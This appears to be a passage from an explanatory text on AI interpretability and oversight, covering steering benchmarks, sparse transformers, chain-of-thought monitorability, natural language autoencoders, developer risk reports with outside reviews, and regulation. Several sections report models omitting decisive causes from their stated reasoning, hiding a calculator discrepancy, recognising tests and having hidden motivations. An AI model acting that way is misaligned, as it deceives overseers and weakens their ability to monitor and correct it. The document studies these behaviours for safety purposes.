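Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with simpler forms of control in *AxBench*, using 500 concepts at each of two layers in two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model. They first tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text, scored by AUC. They then used the method to make the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean

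$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

which punishes any weak rating. An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and one with a rating of 0 for anything gets 0.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: ask for the concept in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA: train a small set of extra weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1: learn one direction for both detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 |
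| Difference in means: average activity with the concept minus average without it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe: a direction trained only to detect the concept | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Methods that were good at detection were not necessarily good at steering. The linear probe was almost the best detector but the worst method in the table for steering. Choosing autoencoder features with labelled examples made them much better at detection but slightly worse at steering. Only one direction came close to fine-tuning, and Wu and colleagues had trained it for control as well as detection. This resembles objective mismatch, where a model trained only to predict may be poor at guiding actions.

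Steering also had a cost of its own. With every method, pushing harder made the model follow its instructions less well.

The comparison may have been unfair to the autoencoders because of how their features were labelled. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels came from an automated process that often describes single words and misses broader ideas. A feature that works perfectly can still get a low score if its label is wrong.

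Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed this up in *Steering LLMs?*. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag their posts by topic, and matched each feature to the tag that best fitted the posts it responded to. They kept the 50 best matches that passed their other checks. To steer, they fixed a feature's score at a high value, decoded the result and added back the part of the original activity that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. Steering with an incomplete explanation therefore doesn't have to remove what the explanation leaves out.

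With the new labels, steering on several forums scored about as high as *AxBench* had reported for LoRA, but still lower than prompting. Most of the gap in including the concept disappeared, which suggests that poor labels had caused much of the earlier failure. However, Jørgensen and Hansen did not run LoRA on their new concepts. Prompting scored higher on these concepts than on the old ones, so they were probably easier, and LoRA might have improved too.

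They found that autoencoders with more active features steered about as well as very sparse ones, so a shorter description did not clearly give more control. They also describe steering as "controlled damage" to a model and see it mainly as a research tool. If raising a feature's score makes the model write about baseball, the label "baseball" is probably right. Control is used here to test understanding, since asking the model for text about baseball is a better way to get it.

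### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained networks to be simpler, rather than using autoencoders to describe networks that were already trained. While training on Python code, they repeatedly set all but the largest weights to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

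They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing some code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do the job:

1. Attach a switch to every neuron and to every other point where the model reads or writes information.
2. When a switch is off, hold that part at its average activity, so that it carries no information about the current input.
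3. Train the switches to keep the error on the task low while leaving as few parts on as possible.
4. Count the connections that remain. The fewer there are, the more interpretable the model is by this measure.

The target was usually a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation. At any given loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuits were also necessary, since the model did much worse on the task when the researchers disabled only the circuit.

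The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive signal for double marks and a negative one for single marks. Later in the model, an attention head (a part that copies information between positions in the text) uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

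Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and the model writes two brackets if the average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.05. Two open brackets among 20 symbols give an average of 0.1, so the model correctly closes two. Among 100 symbols the average is 0.02, and the model closes only one. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then produced it by making the list longer. They could also cause the opposite mistake by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

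The researchers correctly predicted what the model would do with new inputs, which is better evidence of comprehensibility than a small number of connections. They also gained control in the sense that they could find errors, although they did not report repairing the fault. But they examined only three circuits by hand, chosen for their apparent simplicity, and each took a researcher about a day.

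### The price of sparse weights

Gao and colleagues measured capability by how well the models predicted code, and interpretability by the average size of their circuits. For a fixed total number of weights, including zeros, making a model sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions, so there is a Levins trade-off at each model size. Increasing the total while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both capability and interpretability, because a larger model has more ways to arrange the same number of connections.

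Moving the frontier takes more computing power. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Comparisons between models that predict equally well don't account for this difference. With a fixed computing budget, a sparse model would be much less capable than a dense one. Gao and colleagues expect sparse models never to match the efficiency of dense ones, and have had difficulty keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

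An option that takes less compute might be to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. Researchers trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activity into that of a dense model and back. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activity. This made the dense model much more likely to write a single mark where it would have written a double one. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. It is therefore possible to control a model through a comprehensible surrogate, at least when the model is small and the behaviour is very simple.

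*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. Understanding each weight still doesn't explain how thousands of them work together, since one weight can contribute to many circuits in different ways.

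Other designs restrict only part of a network. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) object in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* that many supposedly interpretable networks combine one readable component with ordinary, opaque layers. Such a network may lose less performance because most of it is as opaque as before. Weight sparsity applies to the whole model, so the performance lost to it is a better guide to how much interpretability reduces performance.

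### Matching any network to any algorithm

To test whether an explanation of a neural network is faithful, many researchers use a form of causal abstraction, in which a change to the network must have the same effect as the matching change to a simple algorithm. The network may spread one of the algorithm's variables over many neurons, so they first use a reversible map to translate the network's activity into new variables. They then replace one of these variables with its value from another input, translate the result back and check whether the network gives the same answer as the algorithm does after the matching change.

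Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any network passes this test for almost any algorithm that does the same task. Their main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activity and that, for each possible output, every layer has some pattern of activity that produces it. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify the input from the activity, compute the algorithm's answer and choose activity that makes the network give that answer, so a network can pass the test without running the algorithm itself.

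Secret codes have the same problem. Someone can decode "CAT" as "DOG" by moving its letters forward 1, 14 and 13 places in the alphabet. A different key could turn "CAT" into any other three-letter word, so the message comes from the key.

The researchers also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". The algorithm checks which person is giving and names the other. With a complicated map, untrained language models with random weights matched this algorithm perfectly. A model that could not do the task until about step 3,000 of its training also matched it perfectly throughout training. Linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activity, came close to a perfect match only once the model had been trained.

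Testing the maps on new inputs can expose some of these false matches. The learned maps worked on new sentences but failed on sentences with names that weren't in their training data.

Researchers can also allow only linear maps. This rules out the most extreme cases, but there is evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly, which a linear map could miss. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends other safeguards, such as assigning separate parts of the system to each variable and changing several variables at once, but says they do not eliminate the problem.

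A faithfulness score therefore means little without a limit on the map's complexity. A more complex map also makes the explanation less comprehensible. If a three-line algorithm matches a network only through a map with millions of parameters, understanding the algorithm isn't enough to understand the network.

### Whether the structure is understandable

All this work assumes that networks contain something people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network can handle new inputs only by exploiting regularities in its training data, and that these regularities make a shorter description possible. Networks trained on scrambled data can memorise the answers but never generalise.

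Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a conjecture they call the principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, people could understand everything important to how a neural network behaves, given enough time, good explanations and suitable tools. In its weak form, they could understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue that either form is true, but they think reverse-engineering networks can succeed only if the weak form is.

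The weakest part of the case is the step from "compressible" to "understandable". Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves note that a compressed computer file is not obviously easier to understand than the original. The program for perfect chess is likewise short, but its code doesn't let anyone foresee its moves. A network might also rely on what they call alien concepts, which it needs for its calculations but which can't be translated into human terms.

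They support their view with an analogy to computers, any of which can simulate any other given enough time and memory. They suggest that some minds may likewise be able to explain any other mind of a similar class. But a person could simulate a network by working through its calculations with pencil and paper without understanding it. The analogy also depends on a class of explanatory complexity that nobody has yet defined. Until someone defines it, a defender of the view could respond to any failure to explain a network by saying that the network is outside the class.

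"Most" also needs a definition. An autoencoder that recovers 96% of the loss explains most of a layer's contribution by that measure, but the missing 4% could include the behaviour someone especially wants to find, such as deception.

The small circuits that Gao and colleagues found are evidence for the conjecture, but they come from simple tasks in models that training had forced to be simple. The researchers warn that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". They propose building a series of sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. If people could still predict those models' failures from their circuits, the conjecture would have passed a much harder test.

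## Oversight of deployed AI: what developers, reviewers and regulators settle for

OpenAI's researchers could predict how a small network would fail because they had traced one of its circuits by hand. People who oversee deployed AI systems deal with far larger networks and have far less time, so they rely heavily on text. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

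Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* why the text a network writes while solving a problem is informative. A network can do only a limited amount of calculation before it has to write something down. To solve a harder problem, it writes an intermediate result and uses that as input for the next step. If a problem takes 12 steps in a fixed order and the network can do three at a time, it has to write at least three intermediate results, which a person can read. A network that could do six steps at a time would need to write only one.

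A model's written reasoning may leave out something that affected its answer. Researchers can check for this by adding a hint to the prompt. Suppose a model chooses answer B on 20 of 100 questions, but on 70 when a note in the prompt marks B as correct. The note must have changed at least 50 answers. If the written reasoning mentions the note in only 10 of those cases, it leaves out a cause of at least 40 answers.

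A model's text can omit a decisive cause of its output. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. It always gave an odd number when the formula was removed. The effect depended on the exact prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how often such omissions occur.

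Oversight may only require a model's stated reasoning to be faithful about the few things that matter. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses the term "monitorability" for how well people can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm. A model's reasoning could omit most of what shaped a program it wrote and still reveal a plan to delete someone's files.

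### The price of readable reasoning

Monitorability seems to be falling as models improve. OpenAI studied two proxies for it, namely how well a model reasons without writing anything down and how well it can control the content of its written reasoning. Models that predicted text better after their initial training were better at unwritten reasoning, and some changes to the architecture also improved it. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning, leaving the people monitoring it with less control.

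Both measures are imperfect, because a model may write out the steps even when it could solve the problem without them. But other organisations report the same trend. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening in the institute's tests of unreleased models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

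Developers can also give up some readability for performance. According to a news report that Hashim describes, OpenAI built Astra with "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model do more calculation before it writes anything. It gets more performance from a smaller, cheaper model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model that could do little in one step.

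A factor of two is small compared with what some researchers feared, but in the 12-step example, doubling the depth cut the number of readable results from three to one. Pachocki's figure also covers only how much a model can calculate without writing it down, so it doesn't show how much of its reasoning the model will write down. Hashim doesn't say how much performance OpenAI would lose without the technique, so the size of the trade-off for keeping Astra's reasoning more readable is unknown.

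A second model can rewrite the reasoning, as Kim and Lee did with mathematical solutions, but the rewritten steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. Someone investigating why a model deleted a file needs to know what actually caused the deletion, so the explanation has to draw on the model's internal activity.

### Translating internal activity

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of how its models work, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, while turning internal activity into text looked more achievable. Tools that do this now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the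 main defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

One of these tools is the natural language autoencoder. Like the sparse autoencoders in earlier experiments, it compresses a network's activity and then tries to rebuild it, but the compressed form is ordinary text:

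1. Record the activity $h$ at one point in a text, from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.
2. Give it to the verbalizer, a modified copy of the model, which writes a description.
3. Give only the description to the reconstructor, another modified copy, which produces an estimate $\hat h$ of the original activity.
4. Train the verbalizer to write descriptions that lead to accurate estimates, and train the reconstructor to make better use of them.

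Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure the result by

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activity. Guessing the average every time scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The verbalizer wrote nonsense if training started from a plain copy of the model, so the researchers first taught it to produce summaries of the preceding text. This gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, which further training raised to between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the typical error is still 55% as large as it would be from guessing the average, because the score uses squared distances and $\sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.55$.

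### Whether the translations are faithful

This training does not reward the verbalizer for accurate descriptions. The two copies could even develop a code in which the choice of words carries information that no reader would notice. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

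The descriptions contain many false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that did not appear in the passage. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several points in the text were more likely to be true. Training raised the reconstruction score but barely changed the rate of false claims, so a higher score does not guarantee that a given sentence is true.

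People can catch these errors by looking at the original text. They have no such check for a claim about what the model was about to do, so the researchers tested some of these claims by intervention. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme after a line ending in "grab it", and the description of its activity suggested it would use "rabbit". The researchers replaced the references to rabbits in the description with references to mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activity. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

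In the odd-number task, after researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change to its activity. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme example because the edit did not insert the desired answer.

Such tests matter because the verbalizer is a large language model. Sutter and colleagues proved that a complicated enough map can make almost any network appear to match almost any algorithm, and the verbalizer might likewise work out something from the activity that the original model never used. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) uses a more restricted method to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. The method averages how small changes in a layer's activity affect what comes later, which gives one linear map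 per layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, made the method more reliable by grouping similar activity and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor results. The map is still linear, so it is less able to produce an unfounded explanation, but its output is a list of concepts rather than sentences like the verbalizer's.

Anthropic has used the text translations to look for signs that a model treats a situation as a test. If it does, its good behaviour in tests could be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs on 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark and in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions, where the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The signs appeared in less than 1% of real conversations.

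The researchers checked translations at 50 points in each transcript and counted the transcript if any translation referred to a test. This could have produced many false alarms. If one translation in 1,000 referred to a test by mistake, independently of the rest, about 5% of transcripts would be counted. The low rate in real conversations suggests that such random errors are rarer than that and can't explain the 26%.

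The translations seem to track something real about tests, though nobody can compare them with the model's true belief. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the translations mentioned tests less often when the scenarios were more realistic, and that the rate also changed as expected when they steered the model. These results are evidence against the possibility that a translation mentions a test just because the text looks like a benchmark, even if this has no effect on what the model does.

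### Using translations to find faults

The descriptions have helped people correct a model. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language well before the model switched, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

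In another case, the researchers gave the model a calculator rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and a separate method of tracing causes inside the network supported this. The descriptions were useful for forming hypotheses, even though no one could rely on any single sentence in them.

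Anthropic also ran a contest in which an automated auditor had to find the hidden motivation of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. The motivation led to dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Without access to the training data, the auditor found the motivation in only 12–15% of attempts with text translations, and in less than 3% with other tools.

A monitor also has to choose which points in a transcript to translate, because each translation takes hundreds of tokens (words or word fragments). At 300 tokens each, translating all 10,000 points in a transcript would produce 3 million tokens.

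### What an outside reviewer could conclude

Evidence like this forms part of a larger argument about whether a model is safe to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that there is a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what developers intended. Its argument consists of eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The claim about unnoticed misalignment rests on four others, about earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the actual training process and Anthropic's own tests.

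The strength of such an argument depends on whether its parts can fail together. Suppose three checks each miss a dangerous model 30% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss it 2.7% of the time. If they always fail together, for example because the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves well, all three miss it 30% of the time. The risk report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

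METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers state that they did not change their conclusions during this process.

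Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July 2026, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude.

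Jurkovic and colleagues could reach a view about the overall risk without a faithful account of what happens inside the models, because a model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in this respect whatever its aims are. But this reason weakens as models become more capable, whereas good evidence about a model's aims would not.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered a different part of the argument, this time with extensive access to unpublished data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two reviews show that a reviewer can accept a developer's conclusion about risk and still question the evidence or a claim behind it. Because they concern different questions, they don't show how much the extra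 access helped.

### Estimates that nobody has to read

Two research programmes aim for stronger assurances than tests and monitors provide. One, at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), does not require the model to be comprehensible. ARC wants to estimate from a model's weights how often it would cause a catastrophe, then train the model until that estimate is acceptably low.

ARC's reason is that tests often miss rare events. If a model causes a disaster once in a million tasks, 10,000 tests have only a 1% chance of revealing it, but a billion uses would lead to about 1,000 disasters. The model might also behave well on every test because it can tell tests from real use.

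A single artificial neuron shows what calculating from the weights means. Suppose its output is

$$y = \max(0,\; 3x_1 + 4x_2)$$

and the inputs are independent, each with a standard normal distribution. The sum inside the brackets then has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. It follows that the average output is about 1.99, and that the output exceeds 25 about once in 3.5 million cases. A million random tests would miss that event three times out of four, but the calculation finds it without running the neuron once.

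With many layers, the exact calculation becomes impossible, so an estimator has to assume that whatever it doesn't track is unrelated. ARC calls a method mechanistic if it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Suppose someone wants to know whether more numbers up to $2^{30}$ have an even or an odd number of prime factors, and 60 of 100 sampled numbers have an even number. Ordinary sampling gives an estimated lead of 20 percentage points for the even group overall. ARC's method starts by assuming an equal split and adds only the 20 extra cases found in the sample, which changes the estimate by about two in a hundred million.

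This estimate will be badly wrong if the assumption of balance is wrong. ARC believes that any such failure has a structural reason, which people or programs could supply to improve the estimate. ARC plans to collect this information about a neural network during training, because cryptographers think that some finished code has structure that no practical analysis can find.

ARC now has an algorithm that estimates the average output of simple networks more efficiently than sampling. But its guarantee is an average over networks with random weights, and the weights of a trained network are not random. One of ARC's researchers acknowledges that the group does not fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure and using it, and that continued failure to find good examples would be a serious warning sign. ARC has also spent little time on how to handle realistic inputs or which behaviour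 to reward. If the programme works, it could provide both faithfulness and control, but its description of the network's structure would be one that no person could follow.

### A world model that people can audit

The "guaranteed safe AI" approach allows the AI to be opaque but requires a comprehensible model of how actions affect the world and a precise statement of which outcomes are unacceptable. People write or inspect both. A program must then prove that, according to the world model, the AI's actions will keep the chance of those outcomes below a limit. Checking this proof is much easier than understanding the system that found it.

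The proofs about the collision-avoidance network ACAS Xu apply part of this approach to a narrow task with a few measurable inputs. Applying it to an AI that can send messages, write software and spend money would require a world model that covers people and institutions, and nobody has one.

The main objection is that a proof can't be more reliable than the world model it uses. If a program proves that the chance of harm is at most one in a million, but the world model's probability for an outcome could be wrong by one in a thousand, the real chance of harm could be about one in a thousand. A world model accurate enough to support the one-in-a-million limit may also be too complicated to audit, which is an example of Bonini's paradox.

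Making a world model deliberately vague can avoid some of this. Instead of predicting how a pedestrian will move, the model could allow any speed up to 3 metres per second. If the pedestrian is 6 metres from a car's path, the proof has to show that the car can clear the area within 2 seconds. A limit of 2 metres per second would give the car 3 seconds. The vaguer model is easier to check and more likely to include what happens, but it rules out some actions that would have been safe. People who use it give up precision to keep comprehensibility and a reliable proof, much as Levins and MacArthur did in ecology. For open-ended tasks, requiring such a proof might rule out almost every useful action.

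### Legal duties

Rules in force or on the way require much less than either programme. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Article 13 covers transparency, and Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system effectively. Medical regulators in the United States, Canada and Britain have issued joint guidance for devices that use machine learning, and Britain's Ministry of Defence has its own policy. *The Explainability Trilemma* compares all of these except Article 14.

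| Text | What it asks for | How faithful an explanation must be |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Organisations using a system can interpret its output and use it appropriately | Enough for appropriate use |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers understand a system's limits, can notice faults, and can override or stop it | Enough to know when to intervene |
| Medical device guidance | Makers explain how a model reaches its outputs, when this information is available and easy to understand | No minimum if such information is unavailable |
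| UK defence policy | Relevant people understand AI systems and their outputs | Not stated |

None of these texts sets a permitted error rate or requires a complete account of a model's inner workings, so Rao's theorem on regulation doesn't rule them out. Suzuki and Wang recommend designing AI governance on the assumption that explanations will never be completely faithful. The texts' wording is compatible with that assumption, which is closest to explicit in the medical guidance.

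The AI Act leaves the meaning of "sufficiently transparent" to technical standards, which missed their original deadline of August 2025. The duties for many high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027, and the EU's Council and Parliament adopted their negotiating positions on the proposal in March 2026.

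The two articles can also conflict. A clear explanation may help a company meet Article 13, but Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. Under Article 14, overseers are supposed to watch for this over-reliance. A stop button works without any explanation, but people need some evidence of a fault to know when to press it.

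*The Explainability Trilemma* recommends that developers state what an explanation is for and how large an error they have accepted. A doctor who must act on an image immediately may need a different degree of faithfulness from an investigator who studies it after an accident. Regulators could require such a statement without deciding how developers should explain every model, and reviewers could then test each explanation against its stated use.
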